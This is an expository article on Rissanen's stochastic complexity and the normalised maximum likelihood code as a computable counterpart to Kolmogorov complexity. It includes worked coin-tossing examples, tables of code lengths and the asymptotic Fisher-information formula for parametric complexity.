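# Normalised maximum likelihood and stochastic complexity as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity

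## Codes, predictions and Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the sequence and then stops. It measures how much regularity the sequence contains, since a pattern allows a shorter program. No program can compute it in general. Stochastic complexity is a computable measure with a similar aim, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed between the 1970s and the 1990s. It replaces all computer programs with a stated set of probability distributions, and measures the data by their code length under the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution for that set. Both ideas come from a tradition that treats learning from data as a search for short descriptions of the data.

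The problem behind this tradition is how to decide which regularities in a sequence of observations should guide expectations about what comes next. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald considers three sequences of 10,000 binary digits each. The first repeats the block 0001 throughout. The second was produced by tossing a fair coin. The third looks disorderly but has about four times as many 0s as 1s. Most people would expect the first sequence to continue as before, have no particular expectations about the second, and expect mostly 0s from the third without predicting where the 1s will fall.

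Anyone who looks long enough will find regularities in the coin tosses too. Perhaps each of the five prime-numbered positions below 12 happens to hold a 1. One reason not to bet on that pattern is that stating it takes more than the five digits it saves in writing the sequence down. The rule "repeat 0001", by contrast, takes a line and replaces thousands of digits. Regularities can also shorten less artificial data. In Grünwald's example of falling objects, a table of heights and falling times shrinks considerably if one writes down the coefficients of Newton's law, the heights, and then only the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. On this view, a regularity deserves attention to the extent that it shortens the description of the data. Applying this criterion requires a definition of what counts as a description, and coding theory provides an exact one.

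### Codes and the Kraft inequality

A code assigns a string of binary digits, called a codeword, to each thing to be described. Messages usually consist of many codewords in a row, and the receiver has to find where each one ends. Commas can't separate the codewords, because a comma would be a third symbol. If the code is 0 for a, 10 for b and 01 for c, the message 010 could mean either ab or ca. A prefix code prevents this ambiguity by requiring that no codeword is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives this four-word example. The last column lists the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with the codeword.

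| Symbol | Codeword | Length | 2^(−length) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 |

A receiver of 0111010110 reads from the left and cuts the string whenever a codeword is complete, without needing to look ahead. This gives 0, 111, 0, 10, 110, which decodes to ADABC.

Short codewords are a scarce resource. Once A has the word 0, no other word may start with 0, and half of all possible words are gone. The Kraft inequality states the budget exactly. Numbers l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on are the codeword lengths of some prefix code if and only if

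2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1.

The inequality follows from the intervals in the table. A codeword of length l corresponds to an interval of width 2^(−l). In a prefix code, no codeword begins another, so the intervals do not overlap. Since they all lie between 0 and 1, their total width is at most 1. Conversely, given lengths that satisfy the inequality, we can build a prefix code by sorting them from short to long and marking off adjacent intervals of the matching widths, starting at 0. The left end of each interval, written with l binary digits, is the codeword. In the table the widths add up to exactly 1, so there is no room for a fifth word, and shortening one word would require lengthening another. McMillan proved that every code that can be decoded unambiguously obeys the same inequality, so some prefix code always has the same codeword lengths.

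### Why compressing and predicting are one task

Probability distributions and prefix codes can be converted into each other. If P is a probability distribution on a finite or countable set, we can give each outcome x the length −log P(x), rounded up to a whole number (logarithms are to base 2 throughout). An outcome with probability 1/2 then gets one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/1024 gets ten. Since 2^(−length) is at most P(x), these values add up to at most 1 over all outcomes, and by the Kraft inequality a prefix code with these lengths exists. Conversely, if a prefix code has lengths L(x), the values Q(x) = 2^(−L(x)) add up to at most 1, so Q is a probability distribution, possibly with some probability left over for an outcome that never happens. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) contains a version of the first construction for arbitrary positive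 weights with a sum of at most 1, with slightly longer codewords.

Bédard illustrates the gain with a horse race. Eight horses win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. A fixed-length code needs three bits to report the winner. A code with codeword lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits needs two bits on average, and no prefix code has a smaller average.

That optimality depends on the horses really having those chances, but the correspondence between codes and distributions does not. Someone can use the code of a distribution P without believing that P, or any random process, generated the data. Grünwald stresses that the distribution is at this stage only a mathematical object. If the data do come from P, its code has the shortest expected length of all codes. If they do not, it is still a valid code, and we can still calculate the code length it gives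 these particular data.

Rounding −log P(x) up to a whole number of bits adds at most one bit to the entire message if the code is built for whole sequences rather than digit by digit. Statisticians in this field therefore ignore the rounding and take −log P(x) itself as the code length of x.

Now consider a forecaster who, before each new observation, gives a probability to every possible outcome in the light of the outcomes so far. Multiply the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the product is the probability P(x₁…xₙ) of the whole sequence. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

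−log P(x₁…xₙ) = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁).

Each term on the right is the log loss of one forecast, the penalty −log p for having given probability p to the outcome that occurred. The left side is a code length, so a forecaster's total log loss equals the length of the data under the forecaster's code. Conversely, every distribution over whole sequences splits into forecasts of one outcome at a time, so every code for sequences defines a prediction strategy.

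Arithmetic coding turns this identity into a working compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the forecast probabilities for the first outcome. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual outcome, divides that piece using the next forecast, and repeats this for each outcome. After n outcomes the remaining interval has width P(x₁…xₙ), and a binary number with about −log P(x₁…xₙ) digits is enough to identify a point inside it. The decoder recovers the outcomes by running the same forecaster and repeating the divisions. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), the code is at most one bit longer than the ideal if the arithmetic is exact.

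Suppose a forecaster gives the digit 1 a probability of 1/5 at every position in Grünwald's third sequence. The corresponding code uses log 5, about 2.32 bits, for each 1 and log(5/4), about 0.32 bits, for each 0. With 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros, the total is about 7,219 bits, compared with 10,000 for writing the digits out. The same forecaster does badly on the fair coin because it assumes a regularity that the data lack. With 5,000 ones in 10,000 tosses, the total is about 13,219 bits, which is 3,219 more than writing the digits out.

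### Model classes and overfitting

In practice, a forecaster who isn't given a probability such as 1/5 starts with a model class, a set of probability distributions over possible data sequences, fixed before seeing the data. The simplest interesting one is the coin-tossing or Bernoulli class, which has one member for every number θ between 0 and 1, where θ is the probability of a 1 on each independent toss. That member gives a sequence with n₁ ones and n₀ zeros the probability θ^n₁ · (1−θ)^n₀, so its log probability is n₁ log θ + n₀ log(1−θ). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the maximum is at θ = n₁/n, the observed share of ones. The member with this value is the maximum likelihood fit, the distribution in the class that gives the observed data the highest probability, chosen in hindsight. Since higher probability means shorter code length, it also compresses the data most.

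For the third sequence, the fit is θ = 1/5 and the length is the 7,219 bits above. A quarter of the first sequence's digits are ones, so its fit is θ = 1/4 and its length is about 8,113 bits, even though a one-line loop can print it. The model class fixes in advance which regularities we can find, and every member of this one treats the tosses as independent, so none can exploit the repeating block.

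One response is to use a bigger class, such as Markov chains. In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of the next digit depends on the previous k digits, which makes 2^k contexts, each with its own probability. Coin tossing is the case k = 0. Order 3 is enough for the first sequence, because a 1 always follows 000 and a 0 always follows 001, 010 or 100. Once the first three digits are known, the rest take no bits to encode.

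Choosing the order that fits best favours high orders. A chain of higher order can imitate any chain of lower order, so the best fit never gets worse as k grows. Grünwald points out that, with no limit on the order, the best-fitting chain is typically of order n−1. Its context is the entire past, and the last digit follows with probability 1. The chain starts from the first n−1 observed digits, so it gives the whole sequence probability 1 and a code length of zero. This happens for the coin tosses as well as for the repeating block. The chain cannot be used to predict digit n+1, because the context for that digit has normally not occurred before and every probability for it fits the data equally well.

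Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, defines overfitting as choosing an overly complex model that fits the observed data very well but predicts future data very badly. The textbook example is fitting a curve to n points. Some polynomial of degree n−1 passes exactly through all of them, but because it also fits the noise, it usually misses new points by a wide margin.

The Kraft inequality shows why the zero-bit description fails. If the chain is chosen after seeing the data, each of the 2^n possible sequences gets probability 1 from some chain. These probabilities add up to 2^n, but a code allows a total of at most 1, so no code has these lengths. A sender who picks the distribution after seeing the data must also tell the receiver which one it was, and the code length of the best fit leaves out the bits needed to do this. Any real code for a model class must account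 for this choice in some way, and Rissanen's NML distribution is one way to set the number of extra bits.

### The shortest program

Each model class mentioned so far misses some regularities. Coin-tossing models miss periodic patterns, and low-order Markov chains miss the structure in the digits of π, which look random although a short program produces them. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who were interested in induction, information and randomness respectively, independently arrived at a description method that captures any regularity a computer could find. Kolmogorov's work later helped inspire Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), which chooses statistical models by the length of the description they give of the observed data.

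Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 paper, explains why probability alone was not enough to measure information. Entropy, the standard measure, is an average code length under a distribution. It suits a telegraph office with a steady flow of congratulatory telegrams. Using it to measure the information in *War and Peace* would require placing the novel in a set of possible novels and assigning probabilities to them, and Kolmogorov doubted that this had any real meaning. He wanted a measure of the information in an individual object.

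The definition runs as follows. Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can carry out any computation if it receives the right program. Let the programs be self-delimiting, so that the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends and no program is the beginning of another. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

K(x) = the smallest length of a program p for which U prints x and stops.

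The condition on programs ensures that they satisfy the Kraft inequality. Halting programs form a prefix code, so the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x is at most 1. The shortest programs therefore correspond to a probability distribution, as the codewords of any other prefix code do. Solomonoff's predictor uses weights closely related to 2^(−K(x)).

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, work out typical values of K. For the first n digits of π, or n repetitions of a fixed block, K grows only like log n, because only the number n in the program changes. For n independent tosses of a coin with probability θ of heads, K is very likely close to n times the entropy of one toss. For θ = 1/5 this is about 0.72 bits per digit, the same rate as the code above. No string of n digits needs much more than n bits, since a program can always contain the string literally,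 along with about 2 log n bits to encode its length.

Most strings come close to this upper limit, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^m − 1 binary strings shorter than m digits, so there are fewer than 2^m programs that short, and each prints at most one string. Therefore, fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings of length n, a fraction below 2^(−k), have a program shorter than n−k digits. Fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 digits shorter than the string itself, and fewer than a quarter have one more than two digits shorter.

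This argument holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, with or without computers, and it is why compression counts as evidence. If a fair coin had produced Grünwald's third sequence, the chance that the code for θ = 1/5 would save some 2,780 bits would be no more than about 2^(−2780). The code must be fixed beforehand because anyone who has seen the data can write a code in which the single digit 1 stands for exactly those data.

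### What the choice of machine leaves open

Could the same trick corrupt the choice of the universal machine? The invariance theorem limits the damage. If K₁ and K₂ are the complexities with respect to two general-purpose programming languages, then there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

The proof needs only a translator, a program in the first language that reads and runs programs in the second. Putting the translator in front of the shortest second-language program for x gives a first-language program for x. This program is longer by the length of the translator, which is the same for all x. Exchanging the two languages gives the bound in the other direction. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, points out that universality in the bare sense is too weak for this. A machine that accepts only programs written twice in succession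 can still compute everything computable, but it doubles all complexities. The theorem concerns machines that can imitate any other machine with a fixed increase in program length, as ordinary programming languages can.

A fixed number of bits becomes negligible as a sequence grows, but it may be all that matters for one short string. For any string s and any universal machine U, we can build a new machine on which the program 0 prints s, and a program that starts with 1 runs the remainder on U. The new machine is also universal. The complexity of s is now 1, and that of every other string is one bit higher than on U. *LT^2C^2* (2013) treats this as a fundamental problem for the study of short sequences, since for any given sequence some machine makes its complexity minimal. The choice of machine can also make a simple string complex. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*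 (2008) describes a universal machine under which a row of zeros is the most complex string of its length.

Kolmogorov saw this difficulty and thought it meaningless to ask how much information the string 0110 conveys about another string of four digits. For long texts, he supposed that reasonable choices of machine would give values within hundreds of bits of each other, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. That is a plausible guess about the machines people would find natural, but no theorem identifies them, and Kolmogorov himself doubted that a single machine could be chosen without "explicit arbitrariness". Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory can make meaningful statements about strings of increasing length, but that it means rather little to say one particular string has complexity b. Statistical samples are often closer in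 length to 0110 than to *War and Peace*. For example, a record of whether each of forty patients recovered is a string of forty digits, far shorter than a translator between two programming languages.

### Why no program computes K

The other difficulty, that no program can compute K, remains for long strings. Suppose a program could compute K. A second program could then go through all strings in order, shortest first, compute the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds m. Such a string exists for every m, because only finitely many programs have m digits or fewer.

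How long is this second program? Its instructions, including the routine for K, take some fixed number of bits c. The number m must also stand in the program in self-delimiting form, which takes about 2 log m + 1 bits. So the program prints a string x for which

m < K(x) ≤ c + 2 log m + 1.

This is false for large m, because m grows much faster than its logarithm. For example, if c is 1,000 and m is 1,100, the right-hand side is only about 1,021. The supposed program for K therefore cannot exist.

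The argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has only nineteen syllables, so in ordinary English it contradicts itself. Bédard explains that its counterpart in the theory of programs does define a specific string, but the definition is not a procedure that a machine could follow, so there is no contradiction. Vitányi proves a stronger result for the variant of Kolmogorov complexity that does not require self-delimiting programs. Any program that answers for infinitely many strings must be wrong for at least one of them, even if it may give no answer for the others. Restricting the problem to an infinite family of strings therefore does not help if a program can tell which strings belong to the family. Chaitin found a corresponding limit on what can be proved. For any sound system of mathematical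 axioms, there is a constant such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above it, although all but finitely many strings do.

Although K cannot be computed, it can be approximated from above. We can run every program up to a little longer than x for t steps each, and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted. As t increases, the recorded value never rises, and after some finite time it equals the true complexity. But we have no general way to tell when this has happened. A shorter program may still be running, and deciding whether it will ever halt is the halting problem, which has no general solution. A test for whether the value had reached K would also give a method of computing K, which the proof above rules out.

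The procedure also does not guarantee a close estimate. Vitányi shows that, for every running time t and every margin of error, there are infinitely many strings whose complexity the procedure still overestimates by more than the margin. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* notes that, in general, one never knows how far a one-sided approximation is from its limit. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover on this: "You know, but you do not know you know". At every length n, there are strings for which even a program that is given the string needs about log n more bits to state the string's complexity, roughly as many as it takes to write that number down.

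An everyday file compressor also quickly gives an upper bound on K. If it shrinks a file to a tenth of its size, the file certainly has a good deal of structure. If it fails to shrink the file, that is little evidence that the file lacks structure, because the file may have regularities that the compressor can't exploit.

### What a substitute might keep

Grünwald advises replacing general-purpose languages with description methods that are weak enough for the shortest description to be computable but rich enough to compress many of the sequences that people find regular. Some regular sequences will go uncompressed, which he considers acceptable because no automatic method could find every regularity anyway. Many computable quantities are related to regularity, but only some would be suitable substitutes for K. Four requirements for a substitute seem reasonable.

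A substitute for Kolmogorov complexity K should be computable, meaning that a procedure returns its value and stops. No such procedure exists for K. An approximation that keeps improving does not meet this requirement either if there is no way to tell how close it is to the true value.

A substitute for Kolmogorov complexity K should apply to individual data sets, as K does. Entropy describes a source, so it stays the same whatever data the source produces. Someone with a single data set and no reliable knowledge of how it was generated needs a measure of the complexity of that data set.

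A measure of complexity should not depend on arbitrary choices of language. K satisfies this requirement for long sequences but not for the short ones that most statistics deals with. A computable measure can also fail it. If one describes data by first encoding a distribution and then using it to encode the data, the total length depends on the code chosen for distributions, and Grünwald warns that the same distribution can have a long description under one such code and a short one under another. An investigator must also choose a model class, but can state that choice openly and give reasons for it, which is hard to do for the syntax of a programming language.

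A substitute for Kolmogorov complexity should also support good prediction. The identity between code length and log loss largely ensures this, provided that the substitute is the length function of a real code fixed before the data arrive. The code length of the maximum likelihood fit is computable, applies to individual data and does not depend on how the members of the class are labelled, but it favours the chain of order n−1, which predicts nothing. Rissanen's *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling* proposes a code length relative to a chosen model class and proves a lower bound on such code lengths that is also a lower bound on prediction errors.

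## The normalised maximum likelihood distribution and stochastic complexity

Rissanen introduced stochastic complexity in 1986 as a modification of Kolmogorov complexity. He defined it as the smallest number of binary digits that can encode the data with the help of a chosen model class. This definition does not specify which codes are allowed, and without a restriction some code always shortens the observed sequence to a single digit. Rissanen tried several kinds of code over two decades, and the term now usually refers to the length of the code he adopted in 1996.

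A good code for a model class comes close to the code length of the maximum likelihood fit, which no real code can match on every sequence. The code's regret on some data is its length minus the length under that fit. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, justify measuring against the fit instead of the "true" distribution on the practical ground that anyone can compute the fit from the data alone.

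### From two-part codes to a one-part code

Rissanen's 1978 paper used a two-part code, which names a distribution and then encodes the data with it. A parameter such as the coin's θ can take any value between 0 and 1, so the sender and receiver must first agree on a finite or countable list of values. Two coin tosses show how many bits this takes. The observed share of ones can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so suppose the list contains these three values and each name takes log 3, or about 1.58 bits. To send 00, the sender names θ = 0, under which 00 is certain, and needs no further bits. To send 01, the sender names θ = 1/2 and uses two more bits, for a total of 3.58.

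Converting these lengths back into probabilities gives 1/3 each for 00 and 11, and 1/12 each for 01 and 10. The total is 5/6, although the Kraft inequality allows 1. The missing 1/6 belongs to two codewords that name the fair coin and then spell out 00 or 11. A sensible sender would name another coin for those sequences, so a receiver who reads "θ = 1/2" can already rule them out, yet the second part of the code still reserves codewords for both. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, show that the probabilities of a two-part code never add up to more than 1. They add up to less than 1 whenever two distributions on the list give the same data set a positive probability.

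The codes that Rissanen studied in the 1980s avoid this waste because they do not name a distribution. *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation* (Rissanen, 1984) connected codes for a whole class of distributions with prediction, which led to predictive codes. A predictive code forecasts each outcome with a parameter estimated from the earlier outcomes. The receiver has seen the same outcomes and can make the same estimate, so the sender never transmits it. After 00, the observed share of ones is zero, and using it as the probability of a one would give 001 an infinite code length. Adding half a one and half a zero to the counts removes the problem.

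Rissanen's 1987 work brought in mixtures, which average the distributions in the class with fixed weights. A mixture never gives the data a longer code than the two-part code with the same weights, because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as its largest term. Grünwald notes that, for coin tossing, the forecasts that add a half to each count are exactly those of a mixture over all θ with weights proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), known as Jeffreys' prior.

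Rissanen (1987) described stochastic complexity as the greatest lower bound on the code length of the data, and held that once a code reaches this bound, nothing more can be learned with the proposed models. Mixtures, predictive codes and well-designed two-part codes all come close to such a bound, but their lengths do not agree exactly. Grünwald and Roos report that, for sufficiently regular classes and data, these lengths differ by no more than a constant as the sequence grows, though for predictive codes this holds only on average. Stochastic complexity was therefore still defined only up to a constant, as Kolmogorov complexity is.

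A solution already existed in the literature on data compression. In *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages*, Shtar'kov (1987) looked for a code whose excess length has the same upper bound for every individual message, whatever the statistics of the source. The resulting distribution gives each message a probability proportional to its maximised likelihood. Nobody connected this with Rissanen's work for nine years, and Grünwald thinks this delayed the full development of the theory. In *Fisher information and stochastic complexity*, Rissanen (1996) then derived a shorter code length by removing what the abstract calls "an inherent redundancy in earlier two-part codes", and obtained the same length from the maximum likelihood code. In 1998, Barron, Rissanen and Yu used the name "stochastic complexity" for the code length of Shtar'kov's distribution.

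### The definition

Let M be a model class and n the number of outcomes. For each possible sequence x of length n, write P̂(x) for the maximised likelihood, the highest probability that any member of M gives to x. The member that achieves it may differ from one sequence to the next. The NML distribution is

P_NML(x) = P̂(x) / Σ P̂(y),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences y of length n. The logarithm of the sum is the parametric complexity of the class,

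COMP(M) = log Σ P̂(y),

and the stochastic complexity of x relative to M is the NML code length,

−log P_NML(x) = −log P̂(x) + COMP(M).

If the class contains at least two different distributions, the maximised likelihoods sum to more than 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum makes them one and preserves their ratios. The resulting code lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality with equality, and the sender can encode the data directly without first naming a distribution. Since COMP does not depend on x, the regret is the same for every sequence. It is also the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any distribution can achieve.

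For continuous data, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. If the outcomes have no upper limit, the sum or integral may be infinite, and the distribution then does not exist in this form.

Terminology still varies between papers. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code-Length on Riemannian Data Spaces* (2025) uses "stochastic complexity" for the code length, as here, but "parametric complexity" for the sum before taking the logarithm. *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (2026) uses "stochastic complexity" for the normalising integral.

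### Coin tossing by hand

With two tosses, the sequences 00 and 11 each have a maximised likelihood of 1, from the coins that always give 0 and always give 1. For 01 and 10 the best coin is the fair one, and the maximised likelihood is 1/4. The four values sum to 5/2, and dividing by this sum gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.4 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 0.1 each. COMP is log 2.5, about 1.32 bits. The stochastic complexity of 00 is 0 + 1.32 = 1.32 bits, and that of 01 is 2 + 1.32 = 3.32 bits.

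The two-part code above assigned these sequences probabilities of 1/3 and 1/12. Dividing both by the code's total probability of 5/6 gives 0.4 and 0.1, so in this example NML is the same as the two-part code after proportionally redistributing the probability of its unused codewords. The next table compares four codes for two tosses.

| Code | Probability of 00 | Probability of 01 | Regret on 00 (bits) | Regret on 01 (bits) |
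|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code with θ = 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Equal mixture of the same three coins | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| Mixture with Jeffreys' prior | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| NML | 2/5 | 1/10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Both mixtures use all the probability the Kraft inequality allows, but they distribute it unevenly. The equal mixture returns all the reclaimed probability to 00 and 11, where the duplicate codewords were. The mixture under Jeffreys' prior gives more probability to 01 and 10. No code, including these two, can be shorter than NML on all four sequences, because raising the probability of one sequence means lowering that of another.

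For three tosses, 000 and 111 again contribute 1 each. The other six sequences contain one or two 1s, and each has a maximised likelihood of (1/3)·(2/3)² = 4/27. The sum is 2 + 24/27 = 26/9, about 2.89, and COMP is about 1.53 bits. A sequence of three equal digits gets a probability of 9/26, and each of the others gets 2/39. We have to know n in advance because the distributions for different n can assign different probabilities to the same opening tosses. The three-toss distribution gives sequences that begin with 00 a total probability of 9/26 + 2/39 = 31/78, or about 0.397, whereas the two-toss distribution gave 00 a probability of 0.4.

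Listing sequences soon becomes impractical, but all sequences with the same number of ones have the same maximised likelihood, so we can group them:

Σ P̂(y) = Σ C(n, j) · (j/n)^j · ((n−j)/n)^(n−j), for j = 0, 1, …, n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of sequences with j ones, and 0^0 counts as 1. For ten tosses, the terms from j = 0 to j = 5 are about 1, 0.387, 0.302, 0.267, 0.251 and 0.246, and the remaining five repeat the first five in reverse. They add up to about 4.66, so COMP is about 2.22 bits. Mononen and Myllymäki (2008), in *Computing the Multinomial Stochastic Complexity in Sub-Linear Time*, give a shorter formula for the same sum, which is convenient for checking:

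1 + n/n + n(n−1)/n² + n(n−1)(n−2)/n³ + …

For n = 3 this is 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/9 = 26/9, as before.

The sequence 0000000000 is fitted perfectly by a coin that always gives 0, so its stochastic complexity is COMP alone, 2.22 bits. The best-fitting coin for 0101010101 is the fair one, under which the sequence takes 10 bits, and adding COMP gives a stochastic complexity of 12.22 bits. This is more than the 10 bits needed to write the digits out, despite the obvious alternation, because the coin-tossing class contains no distribution in which one toss affects the next. Every sequence with five ones therefore gets the same 12.22 bits. Of the 1,024 sequences of ten binary digits, only the 112 with at most two ones or at most two zeros have a stochastic complexity below 10 bits.

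COMP matters much less in long sequences. At 10,000 digits it is about 7 bits. For Grünwald's disorderly sequence with 2,000 ones, the fit term is 7,219 bits, so the stochastic complexity is about 7,226 bits.

### What parametric complexity measures

If a class contains a single distribution, the maximised likelihoods are its probabilities, which add up to 1, so COMP is log 1 = 0. Adding a distribution can raise the maximised likelihood of some sequences and cannot lower that of any, so COMP never falls as the class grows. No likelihood exceeds 1, so the sum over binary sequences of length n is at most 2^n, and COMP is at most n bits. A class of Markov chains with no limit on the order reaches this maximum, because for every sequence it contains a chain that gives that sequence probability 1. Adding COMP to the zero-bit description of the coin tosses then gives a total of n bits, and the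 class compresses nothing.

Between these extremes, COMP roughly counts distributions that the data could tell apart. Grünwald derives an exact version of this for a class with finitely many members. Group the sequences by the member that fits them best. The maximised likelihoods in one group add up to the probability that data from that member look most like that member. Summing over all groups gives

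Σ P̂(y) = (number of members) − (sum of the members' probabilities of being mistaken for another).

Suppose the class contains two coins, with θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4. After one toss, each has a probability of 1/4 of producing the outcome more typical of the other. The sum of the maximised likelihoods is therefore 2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1.5, and COMP is 0.58 bits. After three tosses, the more likely coin is the one that favours the majority outcome. Each coin produces a majority more typical of the other with probability 10/64, and COMP rises to about 0.75 bits. After 25 tosses such majorities are rare, and COMP is above 0.99 bits, almost the full bit needed to name one of two coins. If the coins were 0.50 and 0.51, COMP would stay near 0 for much longer, because two distributions that favour nearly the same data can hardly fit a wider range of data than one.

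Grünwald also reports a reading in which COMP is the amount of structure in the data, as seen through the model class, and the code length of the fit is the noise. This reading needs some caution because COMP depends only on the class and the data length n. It measures how much the class could have expressed about data of that length. The repeating block 0001 and the fair-coin tosses therefore contain the same seven bits of "structure" relative to the coin-tossing class.

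COMP does not depend on how we label the members of the class. A statistician may describe a coin by its probability θ of a 1 or by its odds θ/(1−θ). The set of distributions is the same, so the highest probability that any of them gives to each sequence is the same, and so is the sum of these probabilities over all sequences. A two-part code with an evenly spaced grid does depend on the labelling, because equally spaced values of θ are not equally spaced in the odds. Two investigators who use such codes can therefore get different lengths from the same data. A mixture with uniform weights has the same weakness. COMP still depends on the class itself, and can change considerably if we allow only coins with θ between 0.4 and 0.6.

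### The formula for long sequences

Most useful classes have infinitely many members, and the exact sum is often hard to evaluate. For sufficiently smooth classes, Rissanen's 1996 paper supplies an approximation that improves as n grows:

COMP(M) = (k/2) · log(n/2π) + log ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ + o(1).

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of outcomes, and the integral runs over all parameter values that the class allows. I(θ) is the k × k Fisher information matrix. For independent outcomes, its (i, j) entry is the average of minus the second derivative of ln P(X) with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ, where the outcome X is drawn from the distribution with parameter θ. (This logarithm is natural even when the others are to base 2.) The symbol det is the determinant, and o(1) is an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The Fisher information is large where a small change in the parameters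 changes the probabilities a lot, which makes neighbouring distributions easy to tell apart.

Coin tossing shows where the formula comes from. The term for j ones in the exact sum is the probability that a coin with θ = j/n produces exactly j ones, its most typical result. By the central limit theorem, the number of ones follows an approximately bell-shaped curve, and its height at the centre is about 1/√(2πnθ(1−θ)). Replacing the sum over j by n times an integral over θ gives

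√(n/2π) · ∫ 1/√(θ(1−θ)) dθ = √(n/2π) · π = √(πn/2).

For a coin, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1−θ)), as Giurcăneanu, Mihalache and colleagues (2007), in *On the Stochastic Complexity for Order-1 Markov Chains and the Catalan Constant*, confirm, so this is exactly what the general formula prescribes. (Grünwald's tutorial prints the information upside down, as θ(1−θ). The resulting COMP would be negative for sequences of up to 40 tosses, which is impossible.)

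The following table compares the approximation with the exact sums. Mononen and Myllymäki quote a more accurate approximation, √(πn/2) + 2/3, whose error shrinks like 1/√n.

| Tosses n | Exact sum | √(πn/2) + 2/3 | Exact COMP (bits) | COMP from the formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.84 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 4.63 | 2.22 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 13.21 | 13.20 | 3.72 | 3.65 |
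| 10,000 | 126.00 | 126.00 | 6.98 | 6.97 |

The general formula is half a bit too low for two tosses and nearly exact for 10,000. The bell curve is a poor approximation for sequences that consist almost entirely of one digit, and these make up much of the sum when n is small. The table also shows that, under the counting interpretation, 10,000 tosses can distinguish only about 126 of the infinitely many coins in the class.

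These coins are unevenly spread in θ. The square root of the Fisher information is 2 at θ = 1/2 and about 10 at θ = 0.01, so distinguishable coins are about five times as close together near θ = 0.01. Writing θ as the square of the sine of an angle between 0 and π/2 spreads them evenly. With the angle as the parameter, the square root of the information is 2 everywhere, and the integral is 2 · π/2 = π, as before. In general, changing the parameter does not change the integral, because the change in the Fisher information cancels the stretching of the parameter scale.

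Each free parameter adds ½ log n bits to COMP, apart from terms that do not grow with n. This fits the counting interpretation, because an estimate from n observations typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. Each parameter therefore has about √n distinguishable values, and specifying one takes ½ log n bits. The length of the fit usually grows in proportion to n, so COMP becomes a small part of the total.

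Giurcăneanu and colleagues apply the formula to Markov chains of order 1, in which each digit depends on the one before. This class has two parameters, and its COMP is approximately log n + 0.22 bits, including one bit for the first digit. At n = 10,000 that is 13.5 bits, some 6.5 more than for independent tosses. For the repeating block 0001, the Markov class's better fit far outweighs this increase, and the stochastic complexity falls from about 8,120 bits relative to the coin-tossing class to about 6,901 relative to the Markov class. If the tosses really are independent, the Markov class still fits a little better, but the gain averages less than one bit, which is too little to offset its larger COMP.

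The choice is less reliable for short sequences. Giurcăneanu and colleagues simulated a million sequences for each of several lengths and chose the class with the smaller approximate stochastic complexity. For independent tosses with θ = 0.8, this picked the right class in 82% of trials at 50 digits and 96% at 400. For a Markov chain that moved from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.2, it was right in 97% of trials at 50 digits and at least 99.9% from 100 digits onwards. The approximation understates the complexity penalty for the Markov class in short sequences, by about 9% at 20 digits, which may explain some of the trials where that class was wrongly chosen.

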